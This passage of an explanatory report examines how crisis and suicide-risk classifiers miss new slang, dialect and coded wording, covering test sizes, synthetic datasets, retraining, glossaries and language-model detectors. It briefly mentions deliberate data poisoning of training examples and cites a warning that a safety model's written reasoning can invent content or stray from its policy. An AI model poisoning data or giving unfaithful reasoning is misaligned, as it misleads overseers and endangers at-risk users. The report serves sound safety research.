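User reports are incomplete. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak relationship between confirmed reports and how much violating content people actually saw on Pinterest. A friend can report only a message they saw and understood, and nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot. Researchers could link messages to hospital records, but this would require identifying people, and the records leave out most suicidal thoughts. A person who later attempts suicide may also have expressed no risk in their messages, so a missing flag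 is not always a classifier error.

Dialect speakers can supply test messages themselves, as in the Nigerian Pidgin project, where people answered questions about depression aloud. This adds idioms and ways of disclosing distress that an outsider would not think of. However, people may choose clearer or more formal words with a researcher than they would late at night with a friend. People with experience of suicidal thoughts also need support if they are asked to write examples.

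### How many at-risk messages a test needs

Whatever the source of the messages, a small test can easily miss a serious drop in recall. To compare two groups or two periods, the approximate number of at-risk messages needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two recall figures. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when recall has not changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 in each group. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 in each group.

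The whole Kids Help Phone hackathon test had 42 high-risk conversations. With that many in each group, the chance of detecting a ten-point fall would be about one in four. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, so 200 messages from 20 people would give a developer less information than 200 messages from 200 people.

If one message in 1,000 is from a person at risk, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random messages per group to find 200. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of messages, they would have to read 400,000. Paired rewrites require fewer messages because each message is compared with another version of itself. If 12% of messages were flagged only in the standard version and 2% only in the dialect version, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the ten-point difference.

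### Synthetic test messages

These numbers are one reason developers have language models write their test messages. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes synthetic tests of how Claude responds to clear risk, harmless requests and ambiguous cases. Using synthetic messages avoids exposing anyone's private conversations, and developers can produce hundreds of examples of a rare situation. They can also rerun the same messages after each update to check that the classifier still recognises known slang.

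Tests on synthetic messages can reveal what a detection system misses. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes a diary app whose users were mostly healthy and engaged, so its developers tested it with 91 synthetic diary entries. In the entries representing a person in crisis, keyword detection caught 40% of the suicidal thoughts, while a language model's tags caught all of them. But in another set of entries, every detection layer missed an indirect Korean expression of a wish that the next morning would not come.

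A classifier's score on a synthetic test depends heavily on what kinds of messages the test's creators ask for. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, used language models to write 900 crisis messages and 900 non-crisis messages. Their filter, itself a language model, had a recall of 99%. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and only 8.6%, about 77 messages, contained slang or masked language. A filter that missed all 77 could still have had a recall of 91%. Theirs missed only nine crisis messages, so it caught at least 88% of those with slang or masked language. This is a good result, but it covers only terms that language models could already produce.

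The harmless synthetic messages were easy to classify because they dealt with matters such as appointments and insurance. The filter correctly left 99% of them unflagged, but only 86% of the harmless messages in a human-written set. OpenAI's moderation model had higher recall on the human-written messages (88%) than on the synthetic ones (42%). Much of that difference probably comes from the categories tested, because the synthetic set included neglect and psychosis, while the human-written set concerned suicide and self-harm.

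A more basic problem arises when the same model writes both the training and the test messages, because any regional expression it never uses will be missing from both sets. Suppose that 20% of at-risk messages in a dialect contain such expressions, and that the classifier catches 30% of these and 95% of the rest. Recall on the synthetic test would be 95%, but true recall would be 82% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30). Generating more test messages with the same model would narrow the confidence interval around 95% without correcting the error.

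Using a different model for the test helps only partly, because large models learn from much of the same public text. Human labels also help only partly. Akpinar and colleagues had one model write the prompts, simulate the users and label most of the chatbots' replies, then used a human annotator's labels for the final test. The annotator could correct wrong labels but could not add conversations the model had not generated. Handcrafted cases can expose some of the gap, as they did for Mila's guardrail. OpenAI's offline tests have a different bias because the company deliberately selects difficult conversations, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

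### Warning signs without labels

Developers can watch for language change every day without labelling any messages. One sign is a rising share of words that were absent from the training data. Developers can find these by comparing whole words with the training text or by counting how many pieces the tokenizer cuts each word into. Another sign is a fall in the share of messages flagged in one region while other regions stay the same. Changes in the distribution of scores or topics can also be signs.

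None of these signs measures recall. A new video game can fill messages with unknown words without affecting crisis detection, and a count of unknown words misses old words that have taken on new meanings. The flag rate may fall because fewer people are at risk or because an update has removed false alarms.

Recall can also fall sharply while the flag rate barely changes. In the million-message example, suppose a new coded expression causes the classifier to miss another 100 people. Recall falls from 80% to 70%, but the number of flags falls only from 5,000 to 4,900, or 2%. A small increase in flagged jokes containing old crisis words would offset that drop.

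These signs are most useful for deciding which messages to label. If unknown words become more common in messages from one region, the developer can have reviewers read more unflagged messages from there, including some with very low scores, and ask local speakers what the words mean.

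## Updating the classifier as language changes

When people at risk start using an expression that a classifier does not recognise, the developer can add it to a word list, or label messages containing it and retrain the classifier. The developer can also train the underlying language model on more text of the same kind, or give the model a glossary.

| Update | What changes | Main cost | Rough delay |
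|---|---|---|---|
| Adding words to a list | The list | Checking how many false alarms each word causes | Days |
| Labelling and retraining | The classifier's weights | Paying people who know both the language and the signs of risk | Weeks to months |
| Continual pre-training | The weights of the language model underneath the classifier | Collecting millions of words and running the training | Months |
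| Giving the model a glossary | The text that accompanies each message | Writing and checking definitions | Days, once the model can use a glossary |

The delays are estimates because companies publish little about how long their updates take. Researchers have rarely measured how these updates affect crisis recall, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How much of a term's use comes before the update

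An update cannot help with messages that people sent before it went live. Let L be the number of months between a term's first appearance and the update. It might take one month for someone to notice the term, half a month to label examples and another half to retrain and test the classifier. If the company releases updates once a month, a finished update waits half a month on average, which makes 2.5 months in total. If people use the term evenly over a life of T months, then:

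share of use before the update = L / T

If an update arrives 2.5 months after a term appears, 21% of the term's lifetime has already passed if it lasts twelve months, and 83% if it lasts three. If the delay is longer than the term's lifetime, the update arrives after people have stopped using the term.

Real terms are rarely used so evenly over time. The table gives the share of a term's use before the update for two other simple patterns, again with a delay of 2.5 months.

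| Pattern of use | Twelve-month term | Three-month term |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 21% | 83% |
| Rises steadily to the midpoint, then falls steadily | 9% | 94% |
| Starts at its peak, then falls steadily | 37% | 97% |

A slow start gives the developer useful time if the term lasts a year, but not if it lasts three months.

Before it is updated, the classifier may still catch some messages that use a new term from their context. Suppose it catches 50% of at-risk messages containing the term before the update and 90% afterwards. If the term is used evenly over three months and the update comes after 2.5 months, average recall over the three months is 57%. With a delay of half a month, it would be 83%. Nobody has measured how long teenagers' expressions of distress usually stay in use, so it is unclear how often a 2.5-month delay would be short enough.

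### Adding words to a list

*SAGE* (2026), which describes a text-generation system for online counselling, uses a suicide-risk lexicon of more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories. The categories come from psychological theory and clinical questionnaires and cover signs such as feeling like a burden. They should outlast many of the phrases in them, so a developer can keep the categories and add current wording. But someone has to find that wording first, and many slang terms are also ordinary words.

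Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, found 5,895 tweets from September 2022 that contained "smack", which can mean heroin but usually means to hit. A keyword list that flagged all of them would have had an F1 score of 0.009, which implies that only about one tweet in 220 was about opioids. Four large language models that judged the same tweets in context had F1 scores between 0.54 and 0.86.

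A crisis service could combine the two methods by adding an ambiguous term to its list as soon as anyone notices it and having a language model check every message that contains a listed term. The list would still limit recall, as the fast first filter does in the chatbot Ash.

### Choosing which messages to label

Retraining takes longer because people first have to label examples. Usually, the developer draws a batch of messages, annotators label them, and the developer retrains the classifier on these and the older examples. The developer then compares the new version with the current one on the same tests. If the new version does better, the developer releases it and uses its scores to help choose the next batch.

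Labelling messages is expensive, so developers often pick those that scored close to the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. They may also reuse flagged messages, which reviewers have already read. Both choices favour language that the classifier partly recognises. In the earlier worked example, a message with an unknown expression scored 0.27 and one with an expression learned as harmless scored 0.12. A developer who labelled only messages with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would have missed both.

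Suppose a new expression appears in 500 of a million messages in one month, and 50 of the 500 come from people at risk. The classifier gives 480 of them low scores. The other 20 land in the uncertain band because they contain other signs of distress. If the band holds 20,000 messages and annotators label 1,000 of them, they will see the expression about once and may not notice it. The retrained classifier will be better at familiar borderline cases, but it will still give the new expression a low score, so the next batch for labeling will also contain few examples of it.

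Labelling random batches of 1,000 messages would do no better, since the expression would appear on average only once in every two batches. A search for words that have recently become more common would find all 500 messages, whatever scores the classifier gave them. But if the expression were an old word that people already used 20,000 times a month, another 500 uses would raise the count by only 2.5%, and the search might miss it.

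A batch therefore needs messages the classifier is uncertain about, messages with words that are becoming more common, messages with expressions that counsellors or young people have reported, and a small random sample. Such a batch has a much higher share of at-risk messages than ordinary traffic, so the developer has to set the threshold again on a more typical sample.

### How often to retrain

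*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for questions on the Stack Exchange forums that gradually got worse when the researchers trained it only once. When they retrained it every 13 weeks, its AUC jumped each time. Models that predict suicide risk from health records seem to get worse more slowly. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which tested a method designed to last, two-year-old models had an AUC 2.6% lower on average than new ones, and eight-year-old models had an AUC 7.7% lower. Health records contain much less slang than text messages, so a message classifier probably gets worse faster.

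A fixed retraining schedule may be too slow when a major event suddenly changes what people write about. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of sentiment models fell by as much as 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. Developers can also retrain when the warning signs described earlier appear.

More training data does not always help. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Four were versions of one classifier, each trained on one more round of sentences that people had written to fool it. The version with one round had the highest average F1 score, 0.60. The versions with two, three and four rounds scored 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. Sentences written to fool a classifier may differ too much from what people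 ordinarily post.

Most of the 20 models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the six years and better at recognising harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to changing language, but the mix of posts changed too. One model appears to have labelled every post harmless, yet its F1 score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This implies that the share of hateful posts in the data fell from about half to 29%, which would have lowered the F1 scores for hate even if the language had stayed the same. Anyone who tests a crisis classifier year by year should therefore compare recall rather than F1.

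The same researchers also replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. This changed the output of six of the 20 models for more than 10% of the sentences. It changed the output of TimeLMs, a series of language models that its developers update with new tweets, for only 0.3%. But TimeLMs was inaccurate, with an F1 score of just 0.29.

### Pre-training on recent text

Continual pre-training extends a language model's original training with unlabelled text from a new period or dialect. Because nobody has to label the text, the model can learn from far more of it. The developer then retrains the classifier on top of the updated model.

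*An Example of (Too Much) Hyper-Parameter Tuning in Suicide Ideation Detection* (Schoene, Ortega and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether updating a language model with newer tweets helps with suicide-related language. The researchers used TWISCO, a collection of 3,977 tweets that psychologists had sorted into eight categories. In 443, the writers expressed their own suicidal thoughts. The researchers built classifiers from 12 versions of the language model TimeLMs, the first trained on tweets up to 2019 and the last updated in September 2022. If recent language mattered, the versions from around the time of the TWISCO tweets should have done best.

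The best F1 score for each version was between 0.63 and 0.69, with no clear pattern over time. It fell from 0.69 for the September 2021 version to 0.63 for the December version, a larger drop than three months of language change is likely to cause. Training settings mattered more. The team tried 48 combinations of settings for each version, and only about 10% of the 576 runs beat an older design that scored 0.62.

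The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. The test set had about 400 tweets, of which about 44 would have expressed the writer's own suicidal thoughts. The F1 score also covered categories such as news and humour, so it does not measure recall for crisis tweets. If most of the tweets used long-established words for suicide, newer vocabulary could not have made much difference.

The type of training text also mattered less than one might expect. A model pre-trained on mental-health posts from Reddit scored 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 of the general model it was based on. A version trained on ordinary tweets scored 0.71.

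### Pre-training on Quebec French

Khan and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They trained each of nine language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Quebec French. The formal text came from public-domain literature, Wikipedia and the newspaper *Le Soleil*. The informal text came from forums, social media comments and transcribed interviews. They then gave the models the Laval test of Quebec expressions and several tests of standard French.

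They studied CroissantLLM, the small French-English model, in most detail because it gained the most. These are its F1 scores, out of 100:

| Training text | Quebec expressions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| Formal only | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Informal only | 28.2 | 38.9 |
| Half and half, twice as much text | 33.8 | 43.5 |
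| All sources | 33.7 | 40.5 |
| All sources except literature | 28.3 | 35.2 |
| All sources except forums and social media | 34.9 | 41.9 |

Literature accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the gain on Quebec expressions fell from 6.2 points to 0.8, while leaving out forums and social media raised the score slightly. Doubling the amount of text made almost no difference.

Further training on informal text lowered the other eight models' scores on Quebec expressions by 3.3 to 7.8 points. Training on formal text raised six of those models' scores by 1.5 points or less and lowered the other two. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, lost 2.2 points with formal text and 7.8 with informal text. Its original version scored 39.1, still higher than any of the models with further training.

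These results are a problem for developers who plan to train a crisis classifier on forum posts, which seem an obvious choice because they look more like a teenager's messages to a helpline than novels do. A developer could also easily overlook the damage, because training on informal Quebec text raised all nine models' scores on expressions from France, by 5 points on average. A test in standard French would therefore have made the training seem successful.

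Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, would also have been misleading. Lower is better, and CroissantLLM's perplexity on Quebec French fell from 15.9 to 10.5 when the researchers left out literature, even though the model lost most of what it had gained on Quebec expressions. Khan and colleagues suggest that perplexity fell because the remaining text was easier to predict.

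However, young people may not use the dictionary expressions in the test, and the literature that helped with those expressions dates from 1800 to 1960. A model trained on forums may have learned plenty of current slang that the test does not cover.

The text labelled informal also came from a narrow range of sources. About two thirds came from a single web forum, and another eighth came from a forum for car enthusiasts. YouTube comments, which the team considers closer to young people's writing, made up about 6%. The study is therefore a good reason to test forum data before relying on it, but it does not show that messages from Quebec teenagers would be poor training material.

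*Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, used the same collection of text a year earlier. The team trained three models on all 86 million tokens for up to six passes. After six passes, scores on Quebec expressions rose by about three points for two Llama models and fell by about one point for CroissantLLM. The team concluded that a model had to be large enough to benefit, whereas the 2026 study found that the strongest models gained nothing.

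The earlier idiom scores are a weak basis for that conclusion. None was above 9 on a test where guessing would give about 10, and CroissantLLM started at 2.9, compared with 27.5 in the later study. As in the Laval tests, the scoring method may have affected the scores as much as the models' knowledge of the expressions did. Reading comprehension fell in both studies. In the 2025 study, it fell by 2 to 19 points across all three models.

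Reading comprehension matters for crisis detection because a classifier has to work out who is in danger and whether the danger is current. But the test had only 178 yes-or-no questions, and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33. CroissantLLM's drop to 37.7 suggests that it had started to give nearly the same answer every time, so some of the loss may reflect a change in how it answered rather than weaker comprehension.

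### Forgetting older language

Further training changes the same weights that store what a model learned before, so it can erase some of that knowledge. A crisis classifier is most likely to lose the ability to recognize older expressions, which still matter because adults may keep using the slang of their youth long after teenagers have dropped it.

Retraining a classifier only on recent examples can make it miss more people overall, even when a test on new slang shows a large improvement. Suppose 5% of at-risk messages contain new slang and 20% contain older slang. If retraining raises recall on the new slang from 50% to 90%, it adds two points to overall recall. If it also lowers recall on the older slang from 90% to 75%, it subtracts three points, so overall recall falls by one point.

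The usual remedy is replay, or mixing older material into the new training data. When Khan and colleagues replaced half of their Quebec mixture with standard French, CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score rose from 40.8 to 50.1 and its score on Quebec expressions did not fall. But its score on film-review sentiment dropped from 50.8 to 43.1. The average over four standard French tests barely moved, so it did not reveal either change. A developer needs to test older and newer expressions separately and set a minimum recall for each that a new version must reach before release.

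An old term stays on a word list until someone deletes it, and there is little reason to delete it unless it causes many false alarms.

### Giving the model a glossary

A glossary can supply a new meaning without changing the model's weights. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested one for emojis in posts about self-harm in *Just a Scratch*. For each of 100 emojis, the glossary gave the usual meaning, the meaning in discussions of self-harm and how likely the emoji was to appear in casual or serious posts. They trained three language models with and without the glossary. With it, the F1 score for detecting self-harm rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama 3, from 0.82 to 0.86 for Mental-Alpaca and from 0.83 to 0.85 for MentalLlama.

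This is direct evidence on self-harm, though Ghosh and colleagues did not report recall separately. Some of the gain may be specific to their data, where one emoji appeared 445 times in harmless posts and never in posts about self-harm. A classifier would find a much less sharp divide elsewhere. The models also had the glossary during training, so the experiment does not show whether a developer could later change a definition and get the right result without retraining. The researchers warn that emoji meanings change and differ between communities.

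A system can also look up a term when it receives the message. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, trained a small language model to search the web for unfamiliar Chinese expressions before deciding whether a sentence was toxic. One expression became an insult after a television gala in February 2024, four months after the original model's training data ended. Without search, the original model invented a meaning for the expression and classified a sentence containing it as safe, but the version with search found the correct meaning.

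The table gives the share of toxic sentences that each version detected, according to whether the original model had known the term.

| Version | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | 52% |
| Trained, without search | 91% | 85% |
| Trained, with search | 92% | 94% |

Training raised the model's score on unknown terms by 33 points, and search added another nine. Even without search, the trained model often detected that a sentence was hostile, though it sometimes explained the term incorrectly. Five commercial moderation services each detected between 0% and 26% of all the toxic sentences.

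The test favoured search because Cui and colleagues included a term only if Google results showed its toxic meaning. This excluded private codes, which a search would not explain. For crisis services, each search would also create a privacy problem by sending part of a private message to another company. A glossary on the service's own computers avoids this, but someone has to keep it current.

### Jokes and misleading examples

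Every kind of update depends on someone interpreting new language correctly, and public posts can be misleading. When a news story explains a coded term, many of the posts that follow will be jokes or comments about the story, so a developer who collects examples that week may get very few from people using the term seriously. Some people invent definitions for fun, and others may submit false examples on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning.

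When Ghosh and colleagues moved emojis or replaced them with random ones in 20% of the training posts that contained them, the F1 score fell by 2.5%, which gives a rough idea of the effect of careless errors. Deliberate poisoning could reduce recall for a single expression by more than that while barely changing the overall score.

Developers can limit these problems by collecting examples over several weeks, capping how many come from one account or discussion, and having both young people and clinicians label them. Before release, they can also run the new classifier alongside the old one without acting on its scores, and have people review the messages on which the two disagree. These steps add to L, so a service may want to put an urgent term on a word list in the meantime.

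### How helplines update their systems

Helplines can get training labels from their counsellors, a source that most chatbot companies lack. *Detecting Crisis*, a post from about 2018 by the American text helpline Crisis Text Line, describes how its counsellors filled in a survey after conversations. Those they tagged with "suicide" became training examples for a model that moves people at high risk to the front of the queue. The helpline reported that the model identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk in their first conversations.

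The model only changed the order of the queue, so counsellors also spoke to people it had ranked low. The counsellors' surveys could reveal cases the model had missed and supply the wording for the next round of training. Labels from these surveys leave out anyone who gave up before a counsellor replied, and they depend on counsellors recognising the risk, but they are still much better than labels from flagged messages alone. Most chatbot conversations have no such labels, because no person ever judges whether the user is at risk.

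Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes an earlier redesign of the system. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the redesigned system's miss rate was 13% lower than the previous version's, and it raised 52% fewer false alarms. Because the update changed the model's design, the result does not show how much adding newer language alone would help.

In Future of Good's *AI could help strengthen mental health support*, Kids Help Phone executive Justin Scaini says that young people's slang for their struggles keeps changing and that the technology has to change with it. Scaini gave an AI tool a message about bullying that ended with an everyday internet word some young people use when they are considering suicide. The tool processed the word literally and returned an apology for being unable to carry out the request. A glossary entry might have prevented this error, but only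 if the developer already knew what the word meant.

The British regulator Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that some services assess whether suitable technology exists to detect illegal suicide content, as described in its *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*. Ofcom plans to consult again the following spring on technology that can detect a broader range of harms, according to its *Statement* on additional safety measures. The 2025 proposal concerns illegal material, so a platform could meet it without recognising new ways people express their own distress.

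## Detection by language models that reason about the message

A large language model can often use the rest of the conversation to judge a message that contains an unknown word, without first being retrained. But if the unknown word carries most of the meaning, the model has little to reason from. Researchers have tested this kind of detection directly on crisis messages, many of them machine-written, and indirectly on slang and coded words.

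### How the model reaches a judgement

The model receives the conversation and a written policy. A crisis service's policy might distinguish current suicidal thoughts from past ones, worry about a friend, song lyrics and jokes, and state which label applies when the signs are mixed. An encoder classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

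Suppose a user who has mentioned sleeping badly writes, "Gave my guitar to my cousin. Won't be needing it." The model lists the cues: the user has given away something valuable, expects no further use for it and is sleeping badly. It then lists other explanations, such as moving house, buying a better guitar or giving up music. Nothing in the conversation supports these, so under a policy that favours recall, the model labels the message as possible risk. If the user had mentioned a new guitar ten messages earlier, the same reasoning would lead to a label of "no risk".

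The model can write out these steps for a reviewer, but they are not always a reliable account. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content or depart from the policy.

In one test, OpenAI measured how often models labeled an item correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally. The scores combine different kinds of content, so they don't measure recall for self-harm.

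### Inferring a word and knowing it

A model may have learned an expression in training, or it may work out the meaning from the words around it. Suppose a message contains the invented word "dralled": "Haven't slept since Sunday and I've stopped answering people. Just dralled all the time. They'd cope better without me." A model can infer from the other sentences that the word describes a bad and lasting state. The four-word message "properly dralled again tonight" gives too little context for that inference, since the word could mean drunk, tired, in despair or absorbed in a video game.

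The odds calculation used earlier for "I'm dead" shows how much the word matters in each message. Suppose that 500 in a million messages come from people at risk, and that sleeplessness is 4 times as common in their messages as in others, withdrawal from friends 10 times and a sense of being a burden 50 times. If these cues are independent, they multiply the odds by 2,000 and raise the probability of risk in the longer message to 50%. The unknown word doesn't change the odds, so the probability for the four-word message stays at 0.05%.

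In the longer message, the model can assess the person's risk correctly without the definition of "dralled". It infers the word's meaning from cues it has already counted, so it shouldn't treat that meaning as further evidence. If only the word carries the information, reasoning can't recover it, but a glossary can supply it. If an entry defined "dralled" as feeling unable to carry on, and people at risk used the word 1,000 times as often as others, the probability that the sender of the four-word message is at risk would rise to 33%. That might justify a question from the chatbot, though probably not an alert to a parent.

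Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to define slang from LGBTQ+ communities. To separate knowledge from inference, they presented each term either alone, which tests mainly what a model already knows, or with a sentence that used it, from which the model could try to infer the meaning. In the earlier tests of Quebec idioms, where reasoning did not help, the models received only the expression.

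Studies from 2024 suggest that large models know a good deal of slang. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4, with no training examples, detected slang and inferred where it came from about as well as specially trained BERT-like models. In another, extra steps based on causal inference improved language models' interpretations of slang.

It is less clear that asking a model to reason in stages helps. In *Slang Context-based Inference Enhancement via Greedy Search-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cao, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a small model choose a category for a slang term, propose three meanings, and then check the most likely one against the example sentence. They report that the F1 score for word overlap with the correct definition rose from 0.235 to 0.500. But they also report a precision of 0.363 and a recall of 0.411, and an F1 score can't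 be higher than the average of the two, which here is 0.387. A separate measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 0.696 to 0.704.

Larger models did little better than the small model in the same study. GPT-4o scored 0.736 for similarity in meaning, and the small model scored 0.696. The test used highly rated entries from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary. GPT-4o had rewritten the example sentences as clearer dialogues, which explained the slang better than teenagers' messages usually do.

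### Tests of coded words

The meaning of coded words is harder to infer because the writer has chosen words that appear to mean something else. In an early study of algospeak, Fillies and Paschke (2024) found that simple methods based on language models could partly counter it. But in the later alteration study, GPT-4o-mini failed to restore most single code words.

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested models on real coded language in Chinese Google Maps reviews. Some reviewers replace a complaint with words that sound like it. For example, a Chinese expression for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat". Two researchers labelled 7,744 reviews and found coded language in 900. Five models received a definition of coded language and some examples, then decided whether each review contained any.

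| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35% | 68% | 0.46 |

No model was best on all three measures. The small Qwen model had the highest precision but missed more than half of the coded reviews, while Gemini found the most but raised more false alarms.

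Precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews that they had not preselected for codes, they found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%. If Gemini's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one in 20 of its flags on such reviews would be correct. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers had picked some of the test reviews as likely to contain codes.

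In a second task, the models named the kind of code. DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 46% of the codes that give an ordinary phrase a different meaning, its lowest recall for any kind, and 57% of those that replace a phrase with similar-sounding characters that make no sense together. Crisis services worry most about private codes built from everyday words, which lack the obvious nonsense that would show a message needs decoding.

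The evidence is indirect, since complaints about food are not signs of risk. Most of the codes are also puns that a reader can solve by saying them aloud, whereas a group of friends can agree on a code word that isn't a pun. Even the researchers sometimes found it hard to tell codes from dialect. They first mistook one regional spelling for a code and later recognised it as a Beijing expression with its usual meaning.

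### Tests on indirect suicidal wording

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,308 messages that express suicidal thoughts without stating them. The researchers had a language model write messages that combined problems such as unemployment, bullying or grief with patterns that psychologists associate with suicide risk. These patterns include describing life as something that belongs to other people and treating one failure as proof of total failure. Two people then read each message, and the researchers kept only those that both judged to express suicidal thoughts. The set therefore excludes any message that either reader found too obscure to recognise as suicidal.

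Eight language models replied to the messages, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance and encourage professional or social support. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave suitable replies to 86% of the messages, and the other models did so for 36% to 64%.

Li and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to detect indirect suicidal thoughts, but the scores may reflect how the models reply more than what they detect. In a second round, the researchers told the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns and instructed them to respond carefully. This hint should have helped if the models had simply failed to detect the distress, but the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight, including a drop from 61% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. The share of harmful replies fell for seven.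 With the hint, most models were apparently more careful but less likely to meet all the requirements for a suitable reply.

Song and colleagues measured detection more directly with their two-stage system, because each detector only decided whether a post was suicidal. They tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini with three sets of instructions, which they called expert, "bearish" (sceptical) and "bullish" (highly sensitive). The table compares these with the BERT classifier described earlier, on Reddit posts and on a 1,605-post version of DeepSuiMind. The false-alarm rates are estimates from the published recall and F1 scores.

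| Detector | Recall, Reddit | False alarms, Reddit | Recall, indirect posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7% | 2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, expert | 84.8% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, sceptical | 89.9% | 15% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive | 99.98% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | 90.5% | 6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sceptical | 93.4% | 7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, highly sensitive | 99.7% | 54% | 97.9% |
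| Two stages, with a vote | 98.7% | 4% | 99.9% |
| Two stages, with trained features | 98.1% | 2% | 99.4% |

GPT-5's recall on the indirect posts nearly doubled when only the instructions changed, so the lower figure probably reflects a stricter threshold for flagging posts more than a failure to understand them. The higher figure isn't strong evidence of understanding either, because GPT-5 also flagged about 82% of the harmless Reddit posts under the instructions that produced it. The indirect set has no harmless posts, so GPT-5's false-positive rate can't be measured on it.

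The Reddit results also favour BERT because Song and colleagues labelled posts by forum, so every post from r/SuicideWatch counted as suicidal, whatever it said. BERT had trained on about 186,000 posts labelled this way and could learn the typical language of each forum. A language model that judged a post by its content might correctly decide that someone on r/SuicideWatch was only offering advice, and the test would count this as a miss.

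In the full system, BERT classifies short posts when it is confident and passes the rest to a second stage. In one version of this stage, a language model classifies the post under all three sets of instructions, and BERT breaks ties. In the other, the language model fills in a short form about the post, recording, for example, whether it contains suicidal intent, a metaphor or a farewell, and simple classifiers combine the answers with BERT's score. This second version found almost all the indirect posts and kept the false alarm rate near BERT's.

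In a third test, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) compared how three language models and four human experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts and self-harm, or "no crisis". GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts averaged 0.645, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.553.

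GPT-4o-mini seems to label messages about as well as another expert would, at least when they come from public English-language datasets. Both the model and the experts mostly confused "no crisis" with either an anxiety crisis or risk-taking. The study doesn't test dialect or new slang, and agreement with experts would not reveal expressions that both the model and the experts misunderstood.

The instructions also asked for a short explanation, but the model had to give its label first. GPT-4o-mini writes its answer in order, without a separate reasoning stage, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. If developers want the model to consider other readings before it decides, they have to ask for the reasoning first or use a model that reasons before answering.

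The same study tested five chatbots' replies to about 2,000 messages. The share of replies that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. All five chatbots handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

### Specialised filters and general safety filters

Nelson and colleagues built the Verily filter from a language model and detailed clinical instructions. It did better at finding crisis messages than NVIDIA's filter and OpenAI's moderation model, two general filters that cover many kinds of harmful content.

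| Filter | Recall, machine-written | False alarms, machine-written | Recall, human-written | False alarms, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's advantage in recall was statistically significant on the human-written messages, but there were no significant differences in false alarms. The human-written messages give the fairer comparison, because Verily designed the machine-written set around its own crisis categories. NVIDIA's filter may have had an advantage on them, though, because NVIDIA had used that dataset in training. Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily.

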